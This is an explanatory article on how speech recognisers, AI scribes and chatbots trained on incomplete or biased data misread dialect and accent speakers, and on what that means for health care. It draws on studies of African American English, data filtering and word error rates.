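# How AI systems trained on incomplete or biased data misread people, and what follows in health care and other sensitive settings

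## What does it mean for an AI system to misread a person?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that work with language, sound or pictures learn from examples, called training data. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns from large amounts of text. A speech recogniser, which turns recorded speech into text, learns from recordings paired with transcripts, and a program that sorts photographs of skin learns from pictures that doctors have labelled. Whatever a system can do with a phrase like "heavy heart", or with a Glaswegian's pronunciation of it, comes from these examples and not from definitions written by a programmer. If the examples came mostly from other people, the system may produce a word the speaker never used, treat a figure of speech as a symptom, or miss distress because the wording is unfamiliar. A misreading is an error of this kind, about what a person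 said, meant or suffers from, that the system makes because it learned from other people's data.

### Learning from examples

A model is essentially a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts with parameters that produce nonsense. A program feeds in an example, compares the model's output with the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this millions or billions of times. The right answer for a speech recogniser is the recording's transcript, while for a language model it is usually the next word or word fragment in a text that somebody has already written.

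Training normally reduces error across all the examples taken together. It does not require the model to do well on each kind of person, so common patterns shape the parameters most. A speaker who sounds like thousands of the recorded voices makes sounds close to those a speech recogniser has already fitted. When a speaker sounds unlike any of them, the recogniser still returns a word, but it has to extrapolate from what it learned from other people's speech.

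People misread each other for similar reasons. A doctor new to a district will miss some local expressions, but can ask when puzzled, learns from the answers, and treats only a small share of patients. A single model with a similar gap may serve millions of people.

### Incomplete data and biased data

Training data can misrepresent a group by being incomplete or biased. Incomplete data omits some people or ways of speaking, or includes very few examples of them. Biased data covers the group but records it wrongly, for example through prejudiced text or mistaken labels. *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026), a brief from the American health-policy research organisation KFF, gives an example of each. Diagnostic systems may do worse on darker skin because image collections are incomplete, with more pictures of lighter skin. The example of biased data is a widely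 used algorithm for guiding care decisions, which measured illness by the cost of a patient's past care. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Cost was a proxy label, an easily recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters.

The distinction matters in practice because more photographs of dark skin would partly fill the gap in the image collection, while more billing records of the same kind would only have reinforced the algorithm's error.

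Misreading is only one reason for a bad answer. A misread user gets an answer, often a fluent one, to a question they did not ask. A chatbot can also fail because it is missing a fact. If its training ended before a drug came on the market, it may lack information about the side effects and will fail anyone who asks, however they phrase the question. A chatbot may also decline to discuss a dose, but then the user at least knows they have not been given an answer. One rough way to tell a misreading from a missing fact is to have someone else ask the same question in more standard words. If the answer is now right, the chatbot had the fact all along. A refusal can itself result from a misreading, as when a safety filter takes "this headache is killing me" for a suicide threat and blocks the reply.

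### Where a spoken complaint can go wrong

In a hypothetical visit, a patient tells her doctor, "Since I stopped the tablets my heart is so heavy." She means that her mood has sunk since she stopped taking an antidepressant. The doctor's computer is running an AI scribe, software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note.

The first risk is in transcription. The software has to pick out voices from background noise, sort them by speaker and turn the speech into text. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation of scribes in English primary and secondary care, distinguishes this speech processing from the language model that turns the transcript into a structured note. The software may transcribe "stopped" as "started" if the patient's accent is rare in the training recordings, or attribute her words to the doctor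 if it sorts the voices incorrectly.

The next step is representation, in which the language model converts the transcript into long lists of numbers. Phrases that appeared in similar contexts in the training text get similar numbers. Whether "my heart is heavy" ends up closer to grief or heart disease depends on who wrote that text. For this patient, the phrase may be an idiom of distress, a culture's customary way of expressing suffering, often through metaphor or physical complaints.

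The system then has to judge what matters in what the patient said, how urgent it is, and what the note can leave out. It can get this wrong even when it has her words and their meaning right, for instance if patients who talk as she does got less attention in the records it learned from.

In the last stage, the system produces an answer or a record. A note might now list a newly started medicine and a heavy feeling in the chest. Both entries would be wrong, but the note would read well, and the next clinician would probably read it without having heard the visit. In an interview with Shryock (2025), *Are AI scribes safe?*, Maxim Topaz, who studies nursing and data science at Columbia University, described scribes making this kind of medication error, recording a new prescription when the patient had stopped taking the medicine.

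Errors made early on this path can be corrected or hidden later. A language model can sometimes repair a bad transcript, for example when the rest of the conversation makes clear that the patient stopped her tablets. It can also turn a garbled transcript, which a reader would distrust, into a tidy note that shows no sign of the error. Typed messages to a chatbot need no transcription, and some voice assistants pass the sound directly to the model, which leaves no transcript for anyone to check.

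Topaz sorts the errors of AI scribes into four types: fabrications, omissions, misinterpretations and mix-ups between speakers. Not all of these are misreadings. A scribe has documented a physical examination that never took place, for example, but that error could happen with any patient. An omission may be a misreading, but only comparing groups of patients can show whether it is one. Scribes should also be judged against notes by human clinicians rather than perfect notes. In research that Topaz cites, clinicians failed to record about half of the problems that patients raised aloud.

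### Measuring it

The standard measure for a speech recogniser is the word error rate. An evaluator lines up the recogniser's output with what the person really said and counts the words substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). The total, divided by the number of words spoken (N), is the rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the recogniser returns "And since I started the tablets my heart is heavy." It has inserted "and", substituted "started" for "stopped", and deleted "so". Three errors divided by the ten words the patient said give a word error rate of 30%.

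The same sentence shows the weakness of word error rate, which treats all words as equally important. A recogniser that gets only "stopped" wrong scores 10% and reverses the medical history, while one that adds "and" and drops "so" scores a worse 20% and does no harm. Word error rate is a good guide to how much difficulty a system has transcribing a speaker, but a poor guide to how much harm its errors will do.

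The group gap is the difference in error rate between two groups of people using the same system. Evaluators need it because an average can hide a group almost completely. Suppose 95% of users meet an error rate of 4%, and the other 5% meet 30%, with everyone speaking about the same amount. The average is

0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.8% + 1.5% = 5.3%

For one user in twenty, the product gets nearly every third word wrong, an error rate 26 percentage points higher than for everyone else. These users experience 28% of all the errors, but a buyer who sees only the overall error rate of 5.3% will think the product is sound.

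A team that judges its work by the average alone would also pick the wrong repair. Halving the majority's rate to 2% lowers the average to 3.4% but does nothing for the minority, while bringing the minority's rate down to 4% lowers the average only to 4.0%.

A group gap shows that a system does worse for some people, but not why. Perhaps one group had noisier phones, or rarer illnesses to describe. In a paired test, the experimenter rules out such explanations by keeping the content fixed, changing only how it is expressed, and comparing the system's answers. One message might read "I have had severe chest pain since this morning" and another "my chest's been killing me since this morning". If a chatbot sends the first writer to hospital and tells the second to rest, the illness cannot explain the difference. Many chatbots vary their answers from one run to the next, so experimenters need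 many pairs or many repetitions. The two versions must also mean the same thing, which is best judged by people who speak in the style being tested.

### What makes a setting sensitive

A setting is sensitive when the stakes are high, the person has little chance to correct an error before it takes effect, and the user cannot see the error. Much of health care fits this description, as do police interviews, asylum hearings and calls to a crisis line. A smart speaker that plays the wrong song has also misread its owner, but the owner notices at once and loses only a few seconds by asking again.

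The chance that a clinician will correct an AI system's misreading varies a good deal. Medical Economics (2026) reported that 42% of American adults who had used AI for advice on physical health did not follow up with a clinician, and that the share was 58% for mental health. West Health, an American health-care organisation, however, found that 84% of recent users of AI for health still saw a provider. The figures probably measure different things, since a person can see a doctor about one complaint and take another only to the chatbot. When West Health asked recent users why they had turned to AI, 27% said they did not want to pay for a visit, 16% could not reach a provider, and 21% had felt dismissed or ignored by one in the past, so some of them had no second opinion available.

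Doctors are supposed to check the notes an AI scribe writes, but how much checking they do is uncertain. Topaz mentions a large Swedish study in which clinicians estimated that they spent 4.7 minutes on notes, while the measured editing time was 93 seconds.

Some users cannot tell that a chatbot has misread them. In a May 2026 poll, 44% of American adults had little or no confidence that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot (KFF, 2026). Confidence was more common among people who used AI for health at least monthly (69%) than among the rest (51%), though the poll did not test whether it was justified. Being able to spot false information would be of limited use against misreading anyway. If a chatbot wrongly infers that a person has heart disease, everything it says about heart disease may be true, and checking those facts will not reveal that the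 person has a different illness.

### How many people use these systems

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to figures from its maker, OpenAI, reported in July 2026 in EMARKETER's *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust in AI*. In the United States, 29% of adults told KFF in May that they use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. In June 2026, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) asked 3,488 adults about their reasons for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. A quarter use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. In both cases, people take their complaint to the chatbot before any clinician. In an earlier KFF (2026) poll, published in March, 16% had sought mental health advice from AI within the past year.

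AI scribes have spread quickly too. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) examined the 2,784 American hospitals that use records software from Epic, the country's largest vendor. By June 2025, 62.6% of them belonged to a health system that had installed a scribe or was installing one, though this doesn't show how many doctors were using them. Surveys of doctors give lower numbers. Doximity, a professional network, polled its own members and found that 29% of physicians were using scribes or similar voice tools in the winter of 2025–26, up from 20% the previous spring. The American Medical Association's *Physician AI Sentiment Report* found that 28% were using AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes in 2026, a somewhat wider category.

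Uptake can be far higher where an organisation backs the tools. Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026) found that nearly all eligible physicians in one large academic network used them. *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on the risks of scribes, cites a health system where over 7,000 physicians used them in 2.5 million visits within 14 months.

Adoption was lower in Britain, where 14% of the 1,003 general practitioners surveyed for *Ambient AI in primary care* in August 2025 used an AI scribe. Most users were pleased with the time saved, and 55% rated the notes better than standard ones. Yet 32% noticed errors often or always, and there may have been others they missed. The errors they noticed were most frequent in consultations with several people, complex histories and visits not conducted in English.

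People outside the groups that training data is likely to cover best also use health chatbots. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 29% of White adults use them for health, compared with 35% of Black, 39% of Hispanic and 56% of Asian adults. But the Asian figure represents only English speakers. KFF conducted its May poll in English and Spanish, and just 73 of the 2,480 interviews were in Spanish. The polls therefore provide almost no information about Americans who describe their symptoms to a chatbot in Vietnamese or Haitian Creole.

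## How does a gap in the training data become a misreading?

People whom surveys miss are often scarce in training data too, but scarcity is only one reason a model may misread them. Developers may collect a group's words and then filter them out, or labellers may mislabel them. A phrase may also mean one thing to most speakers and something else to a minority, so a rule that works on average fails the minority. If no test includes the group, the developers are unlikely to notice. Much of the evidence concerns African American English, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Some researchers call it African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or African American Language.

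### Too few examples

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to search 12 open collections of training text for documents in African American English. In most collections, these made up 0.007% to 0.18% of the total.

Much of the text the classifier picked out was not in the dialect. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts from C4, a widely used collection of web pages. Even among texts the classifier labeled with more than 90% confidence, they found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The classifier probably also missed some genuine documents, so the dialect's true share is unknown, but clearly tiny.

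The readers thought 51% of the texts with genuine features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and others were company accounts imitating the dialect to sell something. About 12% of the dialect documents in C4 overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. The data is therefore both incomplete and biased. A model can learn much about the dialect from song lyrics and advertisements, but not how a speaker would describe pain to a nurse.

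A simple formula shows how scarcity turns into error. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, describe a group's error as a curve that falls as the number of its training examples, n, rises:

error = αn^(−β) + δ

The number α sets how high the error starts, β sets how fast it falls, and δ is the error that remains however many examples of the same kind developers add. If β is 0.5, a group with a hundredth as many examples as another has ten times as much error above δ.

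Real groups are usually better off than that, because the model also learns from examples of other people. Most of what a model learns from standard English carries over to African American English. When Chen and colleagues fitted a separate model to each group, errors rose in both groups because each model had less to learn from. But where the groups differ, the majority's examples can't help and may mislead.

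### Text that filters throw away

Raw web text is full of spam, computer code and pornography, so developers filter it before training. The filter for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was a program trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from a random sample of the web. It was more likely to keep pages that resembled the first group.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from richer, more urban or better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. Where local home values were twice as high, or the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher, scores were about one percentage point higher. Together, the school and area characteristics explained only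 14% of the variation between schools.

Style and subject mattered more. Among opinion pieces, using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, while doubling the length raised it by 9. A patient's account of an illness is normally short and in the first person, so such a filter will tend to give it a lower score whoever wrote it. The score was also a poor measure of quality in the ordinary sense, since articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same.

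Gururangan and colleagues didn't measure dialect, though later authors sometimes cite their experiment as evidence about it. For example, *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment as showing that filters reject non-standard varieties. Deas and colleagues tested dialect directly by running 16 filters on equal numbers of web texts in African American English and in the mainstream English of White Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American English texts.

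Two of the three exceptions had used Wikipedia as a model of good text, so filters of the same general design can evidently behave differently. This weakens the view that Wikipedia-based filters are the main cause, though that view has some logic. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a filter that keeps text resembling Wikipedia will mostly keep neutral, third-person Standard American English.

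Cruder methods, such as lists of banned words, can do more damage. The makers of C4 discarded every page that contained a word on such a list. *Data Caricatures* reports that this removed about 8% of the collection but 37% of its documents in African American English. Some of the loss was intended, because the list removed many offensive and stereotyped texts.

Filters can also remove text about a group, whoever wrote it. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) studied sentences that at least one of four common filters had flagged. One filter, a list of sexual terms, had flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. Two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of the filtered sentences they read. The students' sample deliberately included many cases on which the automatic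 systems disagreed, so this figure probably overstates how often filters go wrong. But a chatbot trained on the remaining text will have fewer examples of ordinary writing about transgender people, including their health.

Researchers have not settled whether developers need such strict filters. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared standard filters with looser ones and found training "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text. However, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that when German text was limited, training repeatedly on a small, strictly filtered set worked better than a single pass through a larger, less filtered one. Loosening the filters may therefore do little harm in English but more in languages with less text.

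### Labels that carry a prejudice

Many systems learn from labels that people attach to text, and the misreading may start with those people. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on widely used hate-speech collections were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Labellers called fewer tweets offensive when the researchers told them each tweet's probable dialect. The tweets were the same, so part of the error came from what the labellers didn't know about the writer.

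Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found racial bias in all five. Among tweets containing the same insult, one classifier was 2.7 times as likely to label a tweet hate speech if its language resembled that of Black users, although for another word such tweets were slightly less likely to be labeled that way.

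Labellers' attitudes contribute to misreadings. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), 173 people rated about 600 posts, and those with more conservative views tended to rate African American English as more toxic. Training can then enlarge the error. If labellers call a dialect offensive somewhat too often, the classifier learns to treat the dialect's features as signs of offence. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) describes how this leads classifiers to flag harmless text in the dialect.

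Replacing human labellers with language models doesn't remove the problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that all 19 models it tested labelled African American English differently from standard English on toxicity, anger, professional tone and education. The usual safeguard, comparing a small sample with human labels, is unlikely to reveal this. Labels can also mislead when no labeller is prejudiced, for example if an algorithm uses the cost of care as a measure of illness.

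### One word, two meanings

Even with plenty of text and accurate labels, a model can misread a group if the same signal means different things to different people. Suppose a word indicates distress in 80% of its uses by group A but only 20% by group B, whose members mostly use it for everyday grumbling. The training data has 900 examples from A and 100 from B, with nothing the model can use to tell the groups apart.

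The model then has to give everyone the same answer. Of the 1,000 examples, 720 from A and 20 from B involve distress, so "distress" is right 740 times and training will favour it. The model is wrong in 26% of cases overall, but in 80% of group B's cases.

Collecting more examples from B can change which group bears most of the errors, but the model still can't serve both groups. With 900 examples from each group, exactly half of the 1,800 involve distress, so either answer is wrong half the time. If B's examples outnumber A's even slightly, the better single answer becomes "no distress", which is wrong for 80% of group A's examples.

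| Training examples | What the model predicts | Errors, group A | Errors, group B | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 from A, 100 from B | Always distress | 20% | 80% | 26% |
| 900 from each | Always distress | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 900 from each | Always no distress | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 900 from each | Distress for A, no distress for B | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A model that can tell the contexts apart errs on 20% of each group. It therefore needs both enough examples from B to learn B's pattern and something in the input that indicates when that pattern applies. The rest of the sentence, an earlier message, or the answer to a follow-up question may be enough, even if the model doesn't have the speaker's race or nationality.

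The system in the last row of the table is still not safe. Its error rate is 20% in both groups, but the consequences are very different. In group A, all its errors are false alarms. In group B, it always predicts "no distress", so it misses every person who is in distress. Only more information about the individual would help.

In African American English, "my chest be hurting" describes pain that keeps coming back. A system that reads "be" as a mistake for "is" will record current pain and miss that it recurs. Some verbal signs of depression also differ between racial groups. Similar errors can occur with numerical data. In a simulation in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019), a single line fitted to noisy measurements from two groups was closer to the truth for the larger group.

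### Splitting a group gap into its causes

Chen and colleagues offer a way to work out which repair a group gap calls for. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. For any one person, the models' most common answer is the typical prediction. The best possible prediction is the one that a perfect model would make from the same information. A group's error then has three parts:

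- Variance is the error that arises because individual models stray from the typical prediction, depending on which examples happened to be in the sample.
- Bias is the error that arises because the typical prediction differs from the best possible one. This is a statistical term, and has nothing to do with prejudice or with biased data.
- Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction would make.

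The group gap is the sum of the differences:

group gap = | difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance |

For yes-or-no predictions the formula includes weights, because where the typical prediction is wrong, a model that strays from it is right.

Each part has its own remedy. Adding examples from a group reduces high variance in that group. Suppose a model can tell groups A and B apart, but its training data has only five uses of the word by B. In about 6% of such samples, three or more of the five uses will involve distress, and the model will learn the wrong rule for B. Averaged over all samples, this raises B's error from 20% to 23.5%. With 100 examples, the model would almost never learn the wrong rule.

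Developers can reduce bias by using a more flexible model. A model that gives everyone the same answer will be wrong about group B however often they retrain it on fresh data, and this bias adds 60 percentage points to B's error on top of the 20% floor. To reduce noise, developers need more information about each person. If noise differs between groups, no model can equalise their errors unless somebody supplies that information or makes the predictions less accurate than they could be.

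Chen and colleagues tested this on real data. Their model, which predicted from census records whether a person earned over $50,000, missed high-earning women more often than high-earning men. That gap shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. They estimated that some of the gap would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind.

Their medical example shows that small numbers don't explain every gap in accuracy. They predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients at a Boston hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, though they made up only 3.4% of the data and white patients made up 71%. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, which suggests looking there first for more data or better measurements.

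The method has two limits. First, developers can estimate variance by retraining on different samples, but noise and bias are hard to measure because nobody knows the best possible prediction. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) also stresses this difficulty. Second, Chen and colleagues explicitly leave prejudiced labels aside. Their method measures noise, bias and variance against the recorded label, so if the label is wrong for one group, a model can show no gap in error between groups and still misread that group's members.

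### Tests that leave the group out

Developers choose data and filters largely by their effect on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Deas and colleagues note that the main benchmarks draw on sources such as academic exams and video captions, where African American English hardly appears. A filter that removes the dialect will therefore lower a model's test scores little or not at all, so developers have no reason to change it.

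The ReDial benchmark was built to fill this hole with a large set of paired questions whose right answers are known. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 programming, mathematics, logic and planning questions from seven existing benchmarks. Other speakers checked that the rewritten versions sounded natural, and non-speakers checked that they kept all the essential information.

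Across the models tested in late 2024, the average share of correct answers fell from 59.7% in standard English to 52.9% in African American English. The score of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 83.2% to 71.6%. The score of the company's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, fell only from 89.2% to 86.6%.

Some of the errors were clearly misreadings. One programming question included an instruction, in dialect, on what to name the function, and GPT-4o treated it as a general remark. Unfamiliar spelling doesn't fully explain the errors. Lin and colleagues added typing errors to the standard questions until the text was as hard for the models to predict as the dialect, and the larger models still did worse on the dialect. Performance also dropped less when they used grammatical rules to convert the standard questions to dialect than when people rewrote them. The rules miss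 ordinary phrases, such as "wrap it up" for "encode the answer", so tests that rely on rule-made dialect probably understate the problem.

Asking the models to rephrase each question in standard English before answering raised scores, but scores for African American English with this step were still below those for standard English without it. One would expect this result if the models misread questions while rephrasing them.

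### Following a dialect through a language model

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, August 2026) tries to find where in a language model such gaps arise. It compares texts in standard American English with versions in other dialects at each stage from input to answer. Some pairs are tweets in African American English that people had rewritten in standard English. Others come from a program that applies grammatical rules to produce African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. Yang also used a corrected version of ReDial.

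Yang first checked whether a model treats the two versions as having the same meaning by comparing the lists of numbers that an embedding model gives for each. A similarity close to 1 means a near match. The rule-made pairs all scored above 0.98 and the tweets scored 0.92, while unrelated texts averaged 0.41. The model had evidently captured the general meaning, but a high score doesn't guarantee that it captured every detail, and in a medical message one detail can matter more than the rest.

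The next comparison was the number of tokens per word. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that software cuts text into before a language model processes it. Common spellings tend to stay whole, while "buildin'" may become three pieces. African American English needed 0.07 more tokens per word on average, a small but consistent difference. More tokens mean higher costs for users who pay by the token, but token counts are a poor guide to how well a model handles a dialect. Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer tokens than standard English, yet the models predicted them less well than African American English.

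To test whether this cutting causes the errors, Yang fed nine models text one character at a time, which treats all spellings alike. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. The paper's introduction reports that the change narrowed the gap in the models' uncertainty about the input, but the detailed results show no clear pattern. The test suggests that the cutting does little harm when a model is in use. It can't rule out harm during training, because all nine models had learned from text cut in the usual way.

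Yang then examined what the models would learn from each text. During training, every text produces a gradient, the small adjustments to the parameters that would make the text easier to predict. Two versions of the same question should produce similar gradients, but the similarity between the standard and African American English versions averaged only 0.35, compared with 0.57 for unrelated questions in standard English. Deleting 15% of the characters from a standard English question had about the same effect as changing the dialect.

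This result is striking, though perhaps less so than it first appears, because the unrelated questions came from the same benchmark and shared a written style, which would make their gradients more alike. But a simpler measurement gave a consistent result. On average, the models gave each correct next token about 1.75 times less probability in the African American version than in the standard one.

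After learning to predict text, a chatbot is usually trained further with a reward model, a program that scores answers by what people are likely to prefer. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models matched human preferences 4% less often on African American English than on mainstream English, and frequently gave it lower scores. But when Yang changed only the dialect, the results were more mixed. Eight of ten reward models showed a significant difference, but the differences were small and varied in direction. Programming questions scored higher in standard English, while logic and planning questions scored higher in African American English. Reward models like these are unlikely to correct an earlier gap reliably, but Yang's evidence doesn't show that they consistently widen it.

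Finally, Yang gave the revised ReDial questions to eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With step-by-step reasoning, all eight did worse when the same questions were in African American English, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.0%, a smaller drop than GPT-4o's in 2024, though the two tests are not strictly comparable. Its error rate still rose by about a third, from 8.9% to 12.0%.

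Yang found differences at every step measured, but the evidence doesn't establish Yang's conclusion that the disadvantage builds up at each one. A difference in tokens or gradients may contribute to wrong answers, or it may merely accompany them. Yang didn't train any models, and so can't say where the gap first arises. The internal measurements come from fairly small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and commercial systems may behave differently. The reasoning tests cover only one dialect and no medical questions. To find the origin of the gap, researchers would have to train models that differ in only one factor, such as the share of dialect text or the filter, and compare their errors.

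## Whose speech do AI systems mishear?

The dialect tests described so far used written text. With speech, errors can begin earlier, in the speech recogniser. In various tests, recognisers have made more errors with speakers of African American English, people who learned English as a second language, and people with impaired speech. The gaps vary a lot between systems, and a transcript with more errors doesn't always lead to a worse medical note.

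### Five commercial systems in 2020

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested the speech recognisers then sold by Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used interviews that linguists had recorded with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and matched the two groups' snippets by length and by the speaker's age and gender, which left 19.8 hours of speech.

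The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. All five systems had higher error rates for Black speakers. Microsoft's system, the most accurate, had error rates of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, while Apple's, the least accurate, had rates of 45% and 23%. The average error rate was highest for Black men, at 41%, compared with 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women.

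These averages understate the practical difference. If a transcript is useless when more than half its words are wrong, 23% of the Black speakers' snippets produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

Error rates also varied widely among Black speakers. In Rochester, New York, the median was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. In Princeville, a rural town in North Carolina, it was 38%. A linguist counted features of African American English in 150 snippets and found about one for every five words in Princeville, but only one for every 21 in Rochester. The systems evidently had trouble with African American English, which some of the Black speakers used much more than others.

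The comparison has weaknesses. All the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so some of the gap may be regional. The Princeville interviews were also older than the rest and were recorded on cassette tape.

### Sounds or words?

Speech recognisers of that period generally had two main parts. An acoustic model estimated the speech sounds in a recording, and a language model estimated which words were likely to follow one another. Either could have caused the gap, and the repair would be more recordings if it was the acoustic model or more text if it was the language model.

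Koenecke and colleagues first checked whether Black speakers used words missing from the systems' vocabularies. They found few, since 98% to 99% of the words spoken by both Black and white speakers appeared somewhere in the systems' transcripts. The researchers couldn't inspect the companies' language models, so they tested three public ones. Some dialect grammar was harder for these models to predict. They did much worse on "he a pastor", for example, than on "he's a pastor". But on average they predicted the Black speakers' sentences better than the white speakers', partly because the Black speakers in the sample used fewer different words.

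The researchers then looked for short phrases that Black and white speakers of the same gender and about the same age had both said, such as "and my mother was a". They found 206 matched utterances of five to eight words.

| System | Word error rate, Black speakers | Word error rate, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
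| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

The averages are about 19% and 10%, so the error rate was still roughly twice as high for Black speakers. Vocabulary and grammar can't explain this, because the words were identical. The researchers concluded that the fault lay mainly in the acoustic models, which had probably learned from too few recordings of Black speakers. The evidence that the acoustic models were mainly at fault is strong, but the explanation about training data is an inference, because the researchers couldn't inspect the companies' recordings.

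Different people in different places spoke the identical phrases, so this was not quite a paired test. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025), Scott, Liang and colleagues removed the regional difference by choosing 16 speakers who all lived in the Pacific Northwest. Four were African American, four white, four Mexican American, and four Yakama, a Native American people of Washington State. They all read words from a list in the same sentence, "write … today", under consistent recording conditions.

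In 2022 the researchers ran the recordings through speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM. The average word error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for Yakama speakers and 23% for Mexican American speakers. The gap between white and African American speakers was 10 percentage points for Apple and Google, 2 for Amazon, and zero for IBM, whose error rate was 21% for both. Regional differences, the objection raised to the 2020 result, therefore can't account for the whole gap, though four speakers per group is a very small sample.

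Scott and colleagues also tried to find the pronunciations responsible for the errors. Many Americans in the West pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike. A recogniser trained mostly on their speech might mishear someone who pronounces the words differently, and some of the systems did write "cot" when a speaker said "caught". Other speakers pronounce "pin" and "pen" alike, which causes similar confusion. Across the four systems, 18 errors for African American speakers coincided with the "cot" and "caught" distinction, compared with 9 for white speakers. For "pin" and "pen", the counts were 12 and 5.

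The researchers conclude that such vowels drive the higher error rate for African American speakers, but their counts don't support so strong a claim. Only 30 of the 6,305 errors the systems made with African American speakers, less than 0.5%, coincided with these two features. White speakers pronounced "cot" and "caught" differently nearly as often as African American speakers did. The vowels may well cause some errors, but something else must explain most of the gap.

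A larger study also found that individual features have small effects. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2025) used 34 hours of interviews with 68 people in Washington, DC, to examine two common features of the dialect: dropping the last consonant of a word such as "cold", and saying "-in" for "-ing". Each raised the word error rate by about 2 to 4 percentage points. A dialect has many such features, so the effects could add up. The study tested only one recogniser, on recordings from 1968 and 1969.

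Mojarad and Tang then added a language model to help the recogniser choose words that fitted the context. Errors on the studied words fell from 12,734 to 8,283, which shows that context can correct words that the acoustic part gets wrong. However, the language model was trained on transcripts of the same interviews it was tested on, so the gain would probably be smaller with new speakers.

### Have newer systems closed the gap?

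Since 2020, many speech recognisers have switched to a single model that goes straight from sound to text, and developers now train them on far more speech. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested whether these changes have made accents less of a problem, using 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025 by developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Alibaba.

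They ran each system on eight datasets taken from four collections of English in many accents. Most of the accented speakers had learned English as a second language. In each dataset, the researchers compared a standard accent, either mainstream American or southern British, with the accent that had the highest average error rate.

The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between Irish and southern British English, to 26, between Vietnamese-accented and mainstream American English in readings from *The Little Prince*. The gap shrank significantly over the period in only two of the eight datasets. In one, the system that did best with Vietnamese accents still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, which included the Irish speakers, the gap widened again with the most recent systems and ended at about its average for the whole period.

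Newer systems were sometimes much worse than older ones. When people whose first language was Nkore, which is spoken in Uganda, read one set of sentences, Meta's MMS had an error rate 65 percentage points higher than an earlier version of OpenAI's Whisper. Meta had built MMS to cover more languages, and its developers acknowledged that Whisper did better on some standard tests. But when a newer system did worse than an older one, the error rate usually rose less for mainstream American English than for the accent with the highest error rate. This difference was statistically significant in six of the eight datasets.

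These figures describe the worst case rather than the typical person with an accent, because they use the accent with the most errors in each dataset. The 16 systems also came from competing teams with different aims, and a company that used Whisper had no need to switch to MMS. With only 16 systems, a trend has to be fairly strong (a correlation of about 0.5) to reach statistical significance, so some of the other six gaps may have narrowed modestly. Still, the results show that accent gaps had not reliably disappeared by late 2025, even though the systems often transcribed mainstream American English almost perfectly.

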